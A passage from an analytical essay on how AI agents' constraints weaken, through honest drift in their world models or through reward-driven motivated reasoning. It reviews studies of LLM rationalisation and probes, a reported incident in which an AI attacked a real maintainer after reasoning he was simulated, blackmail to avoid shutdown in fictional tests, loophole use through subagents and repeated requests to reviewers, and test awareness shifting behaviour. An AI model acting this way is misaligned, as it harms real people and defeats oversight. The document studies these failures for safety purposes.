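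Engineers don't always keep model and policy apart, because a more accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Eysenbach and colleagues instead trained both on a single objective, which favours sequences of events that are realistic and also earn high reward. They proved that, in an environment with some randomness, the best model under this objective is not the true one. If p is the true probability of a sequence of events and R is its total reward, the best model gives it a probability of

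q = p × R / (the sum of p × R over all sequences)

For example, if a supplier is equally likely to agree to a deal worth 3 or to insist on one worth 1, this model gives the better deal a probability of 3/4. Taking logarithms gives ln q = ln p + ln R − c, where c is a constant. This is the earlier score with w = 1 and the logarithm of the payoff in place of the payoff, applied to events within a model rather than to whole models. Here the pull follows from the training objective, and the agent doesn't need to know anything about its own future.

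As a safeguard, the objective also lowers the policy's reward for relying on events that are unlikely in reality, so optimising it never overstates how well the agent will do. In practice, a classifier estimates this correction by learning to distinguish real events from simulated ones. The classifier could detect that a simulated supplier was too generous, but it is less likely to detect a mistake about what the supplier believed if that mistake left no trace in the recorded events.

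Mete and colleagues deliberately add a similar bias to existing systems, using an extra training term based on Kumar and Becker's method. On a standard set of Atari games, DreamerV3 averaged 97% of the human score without the term and 153% with it. The games didn't test any constraint, and further play could correct false optimism. But the result gives engineers a practical reason to build systems with w above 0.

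MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and Atari games, mixes model and objective in another way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that MuZero's training compares only three of its predictions with a target: the reward, the value of a position and the choice of action. The model doesn't have to reproduce what the agent observes, and its internal transitions from one state to the next have no target of their own. Such a model could easily represent the trusting supplier in the same way as the shrewd one who cuts his price just as far.

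This is closer to drift than to pull, though it isn't obvious. The training doesn't select models for being permissive, and it would keep the supplier's beliefs if they helped to predict the price. But the model didn't come from evidence alone, because the reward determined which evidence mattered. Designers can't assume that such a model is reliable even about reward. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual versions of this kind of training don't always recover the correct model or the correct values, and proposed corrections.

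### Language-model agents

A language model uses the same network to represent the world and to produce its behaviour, so training its behaviour could also change its world model. The evidence suggests that this can happen, but that ordinary training on reward often changes the world model surprisingly little.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming, either by having them imitate worked examples or by rewarding correct answers. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and power-seeking. Imitation changed the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, compared with 1.53 for reward training. Imitation also weakened the models' internal separation between some opposites, such as refusing and complying, while reward training mostly preserved that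 separation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found that reward training made small, gradual changes, which were concentrated in about ten of the internal features tracked and were largest near the model's output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting and the structure of the reasoning.

The changes produced by imitation in Elcock and colleagues' study look more like drift than pull, because improvements and deteriorations were about equally common (28 and 30 out of 60). But breaking a rule doesn't help solve a mathematics problem, so the experiment doesn't show what reward training does when breaking a constraint is rewarded.

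Some training does change what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used detectors trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. When they trained a large Llama model to play historical figures, the scores for falsehoods those figures would have believed rose by only 0.05. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. There, the scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended false claims in 56% of challenges and reasoned from them in 82% of follow-up questions.

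Training also turned the internal direction that separates true from false. Its similarity to the original direction was about 0.58, where 1 means no change and −1 is the complete reversal in Everitt and colleagues' example. So training can partly re-encode a model's beliefs, although the old detectors still registered the shift in this case. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their detectors may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The training used examples rather than reward, so the result isn't direct evidence of pull.

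Many language models reason in writing before they act, and the meaning of the words in that reasoning can change. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that if reward depends only on the final answer, training does not limit how far the reasoning can drift from human language. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit this drift. In the paper's example, a small model trained on reward confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

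In one study, three small models were trained on school mathematics, and other models tried to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning, to test how easy it was to follow. For two of the three, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, while the third could already solve many of the problems and did not show this effect. Different training runs drifted in different directions, which suggests there was no pull towards any particular meaning. An agent that checks its constraint in writing could therefore end up using "deceive" in an unusual sense, but that sense would be no more likely to be permissive than strict.

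Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on this drift limits the reward a model can achieve. But their measure of drift includes the final answer, so a model can count as further from human language just by becoming more certain of the right answer, even if its reasoning stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't show that words like "deceive" have to change their meaning.

The best evidence of the pull towards permissive world models comes from Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They rewarded a small Llama model for one kind of behaviour, such as recommending risky options, then gave it a written constitution that asked for the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the constitution less and increasingly reinterpreted or played down its principles. In one case it reasoned that writing a racist essay would benefit society, because the anger it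 caused would raise awareness of racism. Another language model scored the reasoning on a five-point scale, and its scores were within one point of a human's in 46 of the 50 cases checked.

The bias favoured whichever behaviour training had rewarded. A model rewarded for caution explained away a constitution that favoured risk, and a model rewarded for risk explained away one that favoured caution. So the pull is towards permission only when training rewards something the constraint forbids. That is the case to worry about with most constraints, since there is no need to forbid acts that are never rewarded.

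It is less clear that the convenient reading caused the behaviour. In the main experiments, the model had to say which response it thought was correct before it went through the principles, which encourages it to justify a choice it has already made. When Howe and Carroll instead told models to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. If a trained habit produced the response and the model reasoned only to justify it, the model would probably have broken the rule even with an accurate reading.

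Language-model agents can also break a rule while correctly believing that it applies. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as finding an object under one of several cups by lifting one cup at a time. They instructed the agents to answer only when the evidence identified the answer, a rule the agents needed their own beliefs to obey. Before each action, the agents listed the answers they thought were still possible. Depending on the model and task, untrained agents answered anyway on between 3% and 68% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and their own list still had several entries.

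Sin and colleagues then trained the agents with a reward that depended on what the evidence so far supported, so a lucky guess earned nothing extra. The share fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%, although the agents' stated beliefs didn't become consistently more accurate. In a separate test on one model, they rewarded only the accuracy of the stated beliefs. That agent did no better than the untrained one on one set of tasks and worse on the other two. So the original failure required neither drift nor pull, and rewarding accurate beliefs alone didn't fix it. The failure resembles the bypass Soares describes, but without the elaborate reasoning.

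The world model still matters, as another result from the same experiments shows. Sin and colleagues rewarded the stated belief as well as the action. When one model trained this way listed a single possibility, it answered on 98% of turns if the evidence agreed and on 95% if the evidence still allowed several. An agent that acts faithfully on its beliefs will break its constraint whenever those beliefs are wrong, so drift matters more as obedience improves.

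### Successors and agents that were never aligned

An agent that can edit itself or train a successor can most directly loosen its world model. It has a reason to pass the constraint on intact if its objective penalises deception by any future version of itself, as judged by its current model. But an agent that only filters its own present acts has a reason to weaken the constraint.

The agent may not even have to change its own model. Naiff and Goel review a result about impact measures that depend on the agent's own abilities. If a measure discourages the agent from increasing its own power, the agent can sometimes get around it by creating a subagent, whose actions the measure doesn't count. This works only if creating the subagent doesn't incur the penalty and the agent no longer controls the subagent once it starts to act. A measure that discourages the agent from losing abilities doesn't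 have this loophole. "Never deceive" has the loophole if it refers only to the agent's own statements. The negotiating agent could tell no lies itself and leave the bluffing to a successor, as in Soares's example of an agent that writes another AI. "Never bring about a deception" would cover the successor, but this rule is about consequences, so the agent would have to predict everything its successor might do.

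An agent whose goals were never aligned doesn't need such a manoeuvre. It may understand deception exactly as its designers do and still bluff whenever it expects to gain, and a more accurate world model would make it better at lying. Everitt and colleagues leave this case aside because they study what a training objective gives an agent reason to do, not whether the trained system adopts that objective. Drift and pull become relevant to such an agent only if its designers impose a filter it can't ignore. It then has the incentive in the third row of the penalty-and-filter table, and nothing in its own goals counters that incentive.

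## Whether an observer can tell the two apart

Someone who watches an agent bluff can't tell from the bluff alone why it happened. The agent may have adopted a permissive world model because the evidence favoured it or because the model allowed better deals. It may also have a good model and not care whom it deceives.

The extreme case is AIXI-atomic, the diamond-making agent. According to Arbital, being unable to believe in nuclei and not caring what happens in any universe that contains them "yield functionally identical behavior".

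Something similar happens with less extreme beliefs. Suppose a bluff wins a deal worth 3 instead of 1, but the agent loses K if it deceives the supplier, which it thinks will happen with probability p. It then bluffs when p × K is below 2. One agent has p = 0.1 and K = 10, so it thinks deception is unlikely but minds it a lot. Another has p = 0.5 and K = 2. Both have an expected loss of 1 from deception, so they make the same choice about this bluff however much the deal is worth.

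A side bet would tell these two agents apart. If a ticket pays 1 when the supplier believed the bluff, the first agent will pay up to 0.10 for it and the second up to 0.50. This works because the second agent cares little about deception but still cares about money. It wouldn't work on an agent that was indifferent to everything that happened when a supplier was deceived, including its own winnings.

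An observer can often find out what an agent believes, but not why it believes it. An agent that has talked itself into a convenient belief will bet on it as readily as one that reached it honestly.

### Reversing which model pays

The definitions of innocent drift and motivated pull suggest a test, which is to keep the evidence the same and change which model pays better. Under the earlier score, in which w is the weight on payoffs, the permissive model's deal is worth 2 more, so the agent adopts that model once its credence in it, c, satisfies

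ln(c / (1 − c)) > −2w

With w = 0.2, the agent switches at a credence of 0.40. If it instead gets 2 more under the strict model, the sign on the right changes and the agent doesn't switch until its credence reaches 0.60. An innocent agent, with w = 0, switches at 0.50 in both cases.

The observer can measure how much evidence it takes to make the agent switch, without knowing the agent's credence. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.2 in the permissive model, and each observation is 1.1 times as likely under that model as under the strict one.

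| Agent | Switches when the permissive model pays more | Switches when the strict model pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent (w = 0) | at 0.50, after 15 observations | at 0.50, after 15 observations |
| Pulled (w = 0.2) | at 0.40, after 11 observations | at 0.60, after 19 observations |
| Innocent, but favours the permissive model because it needs less computation | at 0.40, after 11 observations | at 0.40, after 11 observations |

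The last agent adds a fixed bonus of 0.4 to the permissive model's score. It relaxes its constraint too early, so an observer who saw only the first column would confuse it with the pulled agent. The reversal separates them because the bonus reflects the permissive model needing less computation, which doesn't depend on the price of a deal.

Changing the prices alone can't reverse the payoffs, because the permissive model allows everything the strict one does, so its best permitted deal is never worth less. The observer would have to reward the agent for holding the strict model, for instance by letting suppliers see which model it uses and offer better terms to a strict agent. A bonus of 4 would make the strict model worth 5 against 3. A simpler test is to make the models worth the same, so that the pulled agent also switches at 0.50, but its threshold then moves only half as far in log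 odds as it would with reversed payoffs, which makes the pull harder to detect.

The payoffs can also be evidence. If a supplier suddenly offers much more to an agent that bluffs, an honest agent might reasonably infer something about the supplier. The observer can prevent this by setting the payoffs with a coin toss and telling the agent so. The observer also has to let the agent decide how much evidence to collect, because an agent that stops collecting when the evidence suits it would look honest if it received a fixed set of observations.

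More seriously, the test detects only pull that responds to current payoffs. If training on reward has already shaped an agent's model, changing the payoffs now may have no effect. The observer would then have to train two agents, one with the payoffs reversed.

If the threshold moves with the payoffs, the gains from bluffing influence whether the rule against bluffing applies, which is what a constraint is supposed to prevent. This doesn't prove that the agent's beliefs are distorted, because sensible people also let the stakes influence which possibility they act on, as when someone takes an umbrella because there is a 30% chance of rain.

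### How experimenters separate motive from prior belief

Researchers who study motivated reasoning in people face a similar problem. Partisans often disagree about whether to trust the same piece of news. This may be because each side believes what it likes, but they would also disagree if they reasoned perfectly from different starting beliefs.

Suppose a source either always tells the truth or always says the opposite, with equal probability, and it reports that crime fell under a certain president. Someone who already thought it 0.8 likely that crime fell should now think it 0.8 likely that the source is truthful, while someone who started at 0.2 should think it 0.2 likely. Both have followed Bayes' rule and neither has a motive, yet they end up 60 percentage points apart on whether the source is truthful.

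Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to remove the influence of these prior beliefs. He asked roughly 1,000 people in the United States questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, refugees and racial discrimination. For each question, they gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their figure, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

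Whatever people believed about crime, they considered "above" and "below" equally likely to be true. The message therefore gave them no information about the source, and someone following Bayes' rule would trust both messages equally. Thaler's participants thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it suited their political party, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine politically charged topics, and larger for stronger partisans. Participants trusted messages about neutral topics less than those that suited their party and more than those that didn't. A preregistered replication a year later, with new participants, gave the same main result.

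Thaler's model of this behaviour closely resembles the score for the negotiating agent. A person's log odds that a source is truthful equal the prior log odds, plus the strength of the evidence, plus a weight times how much the person would like the source to be truthful. A weight of zero gives Bayes' rule. The experiment sets the evidence term to zero, so any difference between welcome and unwelcome messages must come from the last term or from some mistake.

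He considered several such mistakes and found them unlikely explanations. For example, people might have misreported their middle figure or misunderstood what the unreliable source did.

The result shows that the motive exists, but not that it matters much when people have real evidence. Of the eight earlier experiments Thaler lists that gave people informative news, three found that people responded more strongly to good news than to bad, and five did not. He also cites researchers, including Pennycook and Rand, who argue that lazy thinking or a general reluctance to update explains far more than motive does. Thaler says there is more consistent evidence that people avoid unwelcome information, as Armstrong's agent does when it declines to ask a question.

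People's existing errors could also be evidence of their motives. Messages from the unreliable source always pushed people further from the truth, and on the politically charged topics people trusted these messages more than the accurate ones. Thaler's explanation is that motives had already biased people's answers, so false messages tended to match what they wanted to believe. An agent is similarly suspect if its existing mistakes mostly loosen its constraint, though this can have innocent causes.

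An observer could adapt the experiment for the negotiating agent. The agent would estimate what share of suppliers would believe a bluff, choosing a figure it considered equally likely to be too high or too low. A source of unknown reliability would then say the true share was lower, which suits an agent that wants to bluff, or higher, which doesn't. An innocent agent would trust both reports equally.

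AI systems are easier to test than people in one way. An observer can save an agent's exact state, run it once under each set of payoffs, and know that both runs began with the same beliefs. Nobody can do this with a person, so Thaler had to design his questions to cancel out differences between people.

### Reversing the rewards in training

Howe and Carroll came close to reversing the payoffs during training in the experiment in which models explained away a constitution that opposed what they had been rewarded for. They trained Llama 3 8B in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The other four used two sets of just under 300 choices each, one between a safe option and a risky one, and the other between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later. For each set, they trained one model towards each option.

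Training lasted ten rounds. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to every question, and the training used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Motivated reasoning increased over training in all five settings, according to the language model judge.

To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 answers and gave the same score as the judge on 27 of them. With the scores reduced to two categories, roughly genuine and motivated, kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but all 50 answers came from one setting and one round of training. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, so they couldn't estimate how much the results vary between runs.

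The agreement suggests that the judge and a human recognise the same thing, but it doesn't establish that this thing is a motive. The judge looked for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, which also occur in honest but poor reasoning. A system whose reading of "harm" had changed innocently might explain the change clumsily and score high for motivated reasoning, while a system with a strong motive might argue well and score low.

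The experiment therefore lacks a comparison case in which a model reinterprets its constitution honestly. For example, researchers could give a model good evidence that a principle doesn't apply to some kind of request, without rewarding it for granting such requests. If the judge scored that model's reasoning as genuine and the rewarded model's as motivated, the judge's scores would be much better evidence of pull.

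Training models in opposite directions helps, because it rules out the possibility that any training would increase Llama's preference for risk, or for caution. But Howe and Carroll reversed the constitution along with the reward, so every model was given a constitution that opposed its training. A fuller design would also give both models the same constitution and ask each what its ambiguous principles require. If each model interpreted them in favour of whatever its training had rewarded, that would look like pull.

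It still wouldn't be conclusive, because rewards also carry information. A model rewarded for recommending the immediate benefit might have reasonably concluded that its users prefer immediate benefits. It would then read a principle about helpfulness differently from a model with the opposite training, because the two had learned different things about users. This is the problem of differing priors again, since the training that creates the motive may also create the priors. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling both models what the users want.

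Reading a model's reasoning more carefully won't necessarily let an observer tell the two apart. Howe and Carroll point out that whether a model's written reasoning accurately records its thinking is a separate question from whether that thinking is biased. A model could faithfully report thoughts it reached because it wanted the conclusion. Such reasoning can also mislead a weaker AI model used as a monitor.

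### Looking for rationalisation inside a model

A model's internal activity might reveal why it reached a conclusion even when its words don't. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this on three small language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They asked each model multiple-choice questions from four standard collections, covering general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra, then repeated the questions with a hint that favoured one answer. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a label in the question's formatting that marked one choice as correct.

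The researchers ran each question with and without the hint and compared the answers. They called a case motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, aligned if it would have given that answer anyway, and resistant if it kept a different answer. The models chose their words without randomness, so a changed answer wasn't due to chance.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity, to recognise motivated cases. They mostly left out cases in which the model openly mentioned the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from all others with scores of 65% to 82%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so guessing would score 50%. Probes in this range misrank between about one pair in three and one in six, so they are useful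 for choosing cases to examine but not reliable enough to decide whether a particular case is motivated.

They also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning and tried to tell motivated cases from aligned ones. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied at the end did better, though only slightly for Llama.

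Another measurement suggests why the written reasoning reveals so little. In one of the Qwen tests, a probe was 99% accurate at identifying the answer the hint favoured at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to about 25%, the level expected by chance, in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to use the hint again when it chooses an answer, without mentioning it.

This is promising, but Mirtaheri and Belkin use "motivated" for any answer that changed because of the hint, even though a hint offers no payoff. Someone unsure of an answer who hears that an expert favours B has a good reason to choose B, though they may be at fault for not mentioning the expert. By the definitions used for the negotiating agent, some of these cases are honest updates on evidence. The probes detect that something influenced the answer, but an observer also wants to know whether it was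 evidence or a payoff.

Researchers could adapt the method of labelling cases to identify the pull towards permissive readings. They could replace the hint with a payoff, so that one reading of a rule lets the agent earn more, and run each case again with the payoff removed or reversed. If the answer changed, they would label the case as pull, and they could train a probe on those labels. It would then be important to test the probe in situations unlike those it was trained on. Mirtaheri and Belkin say their own results still need testing beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

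### The belief that a situation is only a test

The distinction already matters because current AI systems often come to believe that their situation is only a test. If an agent decides that the people it is dealing with are simulated, an act that would otherwise harm them seems to harm nobody. The agent can infer this soundly, since researchers do run many evaluations in simulated settings, but it can also adopt the belief because it makes the act seem permissible.

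The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered a case of this in July 2026, when it gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network but with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it targeted the maintainer of an unrelated software project while describing that person as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions the incident as a sign that AI systems don't always behave as their developers intend.

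In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulator and asked the model whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file was not evidence either way. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

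Like the participants in Thaler's experiment, the model drew a welcome conclusion from facts that didn't support it. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably used a form of motivated reasoning. They note that it made more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

But the one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, a model had to rely on bad arguments only if it said otherwise. A system that honestly but too confidently believed that cybersecurity exercises are staged would make the same one-sided mistakes.

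A second result is harder to explain this way. As the model continued its attack, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 runs. It judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, towards a link in one, and neither way in six. A strong prior belief should weaken when new evidence contradicts it. The model might have made an honest mistake by treating its own earlier actions as a sign that the target was legitimate, but the pull towards a permissive world model seems the more likely explanation.

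Changing which conclusion permits the model to act would be a better test than either. Suppose an exercise includes both simulated people and real volunteers, and the rules allow the model to target only one group. The observer would keep every fact about a particular person the same and change only which group the model may target. An honest reasoner would reach the same conclusion both times about whether the person was real, while a motivated one would tend to place the person in whichever group it was allowed to target.

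The belief may also have influenced the model's actions less than its reasoning suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues put up to 16 pieces of information in the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person. It still continued in all 25 runs. This looks more like the bypass that Soares describes, or a plain failure to act on a belief, than like drift or pull, and an observer who only asked the model what it believed would have missed it.

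A model that believes it is being tested does not always become more permissive. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally held back when they suspected a test of their alignment, that is, of whether they would behave as intended. In a larger set of simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and misbehaved less. So believing that the target is simulated tends to loosen a constraint, while believing that someone is checking for obedience tends to tighten it, and a model could believe both at once.

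Measurements of test awareness therefore need to include the direction in which it changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company's report on a later model, Mythos 5.2, for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic did find that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts it audited.

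The same problem affects the payoff-reversal test. An agent that recognises the test might switch at 0.50 under both sets of payoffs because it knows that someone is watching. A threshold that moves with the payoffs is still good evidence of pull, but one that doesn't move is much weaker evidence that there is none.

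## Whether the two failures need different remedies

Few remedies work for both failures, so it matters that an observer can't always tell them apart. To deal with innocent drift, designers need a way to work out what "deceive" refers to in a new world model, whereas motivated pull requires them to keep the payoff from influencing the answer. Several remedies that stop cruder forms of pull don't stop selective search, in which every update is honest but the payoff determines what evidence the agent collects.

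### Carrying a constraint into a new model

The most direct remedy for drift is to translate, using something like de Blanc's map from new states to old ones. This works well when the new model keeps the distinctions the constraint relies on, and designers can make that more likely by choosing the constraint's terms carefully. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that their conditions could be used by scientists to check whether a concept is likely to survive in theories nobody has thought of yet. Designers could run the same check on "false belief".

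The supplier's belief failed that check earlier because a price cut alone doesn't reveal it, but the designers can choose other observations. One roll of a loaded die reveals little about its bias, but the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of it. Similarly, suppose the supplier's messages to his boss and his questions to the agent each reveal whether he believes in the rival offer, and have nothing else in common. His belief then meets both conditions, and any model that explains why the messages and questions agree must contain it in some form.

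The result tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Anyone who has seen one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. Their theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits. But many concepts don't meet the theorem's conditions, and an agent may not use a translation even when one is guaranteed to exist, so the theorem doesn't protect against the pull towards permissive world models.

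Arbital suggests giving the agent a description of what to look for and having it search again whenever its model changes. Carbon, for example, might be described as a thing that bonds to four others like it in a tetrahedron. Designers could instead label examples, so that a diamond is whatever causes pictures of diamonds. For deception, they might label a few thousand recorded negotiations and have the agent find what the deceptive ones have in common. If several things fit, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant instead of acting on a blend.

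Asking people is probably the best remedy for cases that the old terms never covered, such as a supplier who consciously dismisses a bluff but still shifts his sense of a fair price. But the agent has to find those people in its new model, and its definition of "programmer" may no longer fit that model. In Arbital's example, an agent that expects its programmers to consist of carbon atoms finds only quantum fields. Designers could tell it to look for whoever caused its code to exist, a description that doesn't mention atoms. Or they could define the answer as whatever arrives over a particular channel, but the agent might then take control of the channel. The problem of finding the right people seems remote for a negotiating agent that emails its company's lawyers.

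The pull towards permissive models is the more practical worry, since an agent that decides whom to ask can influence the answer and can keep asking until someone approves. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of approving a doubtful bluff, and one approval is enough. An agent that asks up to five reviewers gets approval 67% of the time, and asking up to ten raises that to 89%. The limits on selective stopping don't apply, because the agent treats each answer as permission rather than as evidence to weigh against earlier answers. The company can prevent this by choosing the reviewer itself and making the first answer final. It still has to pay for people's time, and Arbital notes that programmers might have to inspect the model again after each change of ontology.

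Designers could also keep the old, strict model and use it only to judge the constraint. The negotiating agent would forecast prices with the permissive model, while a separate check ran each proposed message through the strict one. Changes to the forecasting model would then not affect what the agent may say. This blocks drift and the simplest kind of pull without stopping the agent from learning facts. If two hardened negotiators never believe each other, the strict model can represent that.

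Running two models takes more resources, and the old one will be applied to situations its builders didn't anticipate. If the supplier replaces its sales staff with a team of AI agents, the strict model may be unable to represent what such a team believes. Someone then has to describe the new situation in the old terms, which brings back the translation problem. Keeping the old model also doesn't prevent selective search. An agent that thinks there is a 0.4 chance it is deceiving this supplier, under a rule with a cut-off of 0.5, still gains by not finding out.

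Arbital mentions a subtler version, in which the agent treats the boundaries of a category as a historical fact. Nothing the agent does now can change what its designers meant by "deceive" when they wrote the rule, so it would have no incentive to tamper with the category. But it would still have to infer that meaning using its current model and the records it consults, and it could stop reading once the records supported the interpretation it wanted. One research goal Arbital lists is a proof that an agent would treat categories this way.

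### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

An agent that knows why people object to deception, and not only how its designers defined it, might recognise what the rule against deception was meant to protect even if its world model has no concept of belief. No experiment has tested this directly, but Anthropic has tested whether giving an AI reasons helps it behave well in unfamiliar situations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its tests place the model in fictional dilemmas where it has a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The main score is the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

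Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those used to test it. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples by instructing the model to think about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in the new examples also behaved well, but it explained its values more often. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

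A much smaller set of examples, 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million, again cut misbehaviour to about 1%, and the model did better on a broader audit. In these examples, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the training looks quite different from the tests. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

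They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that demonstrations alone can teach too little. It is weaker evidence about the value of reasons, because the rewritten answers probably differed from the originals in other ways, including overall quality. The tests also change the situation without changing how the model represents it. Sonnet 4 already had usable concepts of blackmail and sabotage, and nobody replaced them between training and testing. The reinforcement learning could have altered those concepts, but it rewarded harmless behaviour, so it created no pressure to loosen them. To test the remedy against drift, researchers could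 train one model on reasons and another on demonstrations, change how both represent other people's beliefs, and see which still refused to deceive.

The results are slightly more relevant to the pull towards permissive world models. One model without the advice training chose blackmail, calling it "an ethical gray area" and going ahead because its goal was at stake. After the training, a model in the same position concluded that using private information to coerce someone would be wrong. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in training that encourages this, which is where the pull should be strongest. They also didn't test whether a model with better reasons would search for evidence more fairly.

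### Judging future acts by the present model

An agent has less to gain from loosening its model if it judges its future bluffs by its current model. In the earlier comparison of penalties and filters, this removed any advantage of loosening over bluffing openly, provided the constraint was a penalty inside the agent's objective.

It can discourage selective stopping too. Suppose the agent again starts with credences of 0.8 in the strict model and 0.2 in the permissive one, and stops collecting evidence if the two become equal. In the case that meets the limits exactly, 400 of 1,000 such agents adopt the permissive model, 200 of them wrongly. Each adoption gains 2, which averages 0.8 per agent. Each wrong adoption also leads to a deception with a penalty of K, which averages 0.2K per agent. An agent that counts these deceptions in advance will avoid the plan if K is above 4, but an agent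 that expects to judge each bluff by its later model counts none of them.

This remedy does not prevent drift, because the present model changes as the agent learns. If seven honest updates each remove a tenth of what the constraint still covers, less than half of the original coverage remains, even though the agent used its present model throughout. The remedy also makes correction harder, because an agent that plans this way may have an incentive to preserve its model, as in Claim 8 of Everitt and colleagues. By contrast, the agent in their Claim 9 resists neither correction nor drift.

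### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A more thorough remedy for pull is to have acts judged by a system that gains nothing from the answer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. Scientist AI could check the actions of other AI agents by estimating the probability that an action would cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high.

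An accurate forecast can still affect events, as when an election prediction changes how people vote. The 2025 proposal therefore suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system didn't exist or had no effect.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worked out the predictor in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their design, most training text becomes a record that somebody said something, such as "the supplier wrote that this was his lowest price". Only measurements, computations and proofs count as observed facts. The predictor also has to estimate whether each recorded claim is true, so it learns to distinguish what people say from what is true. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as a person would, and Bengio and colleagues fear that these models pick up human drives in the process.

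Training then moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data and a stated starting point. A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might account for the answer, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much each proposed output would raise the odds of some harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the output if the increase reaches a set threshold. In the negotiation, the agent would propose a bluff and the guardrail would use the predictor to estimate how likely the supplier was to end up with a false belief.

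The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that no part of training may reward or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have, or are expected to have, once people use it. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. But developers may not, for instance, release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that would favour versions that make the world easier to predict. They may record what happened and add it to the data for a later system. Nothing in this process corresponds to w, the weight on payoffs in the earlier score.

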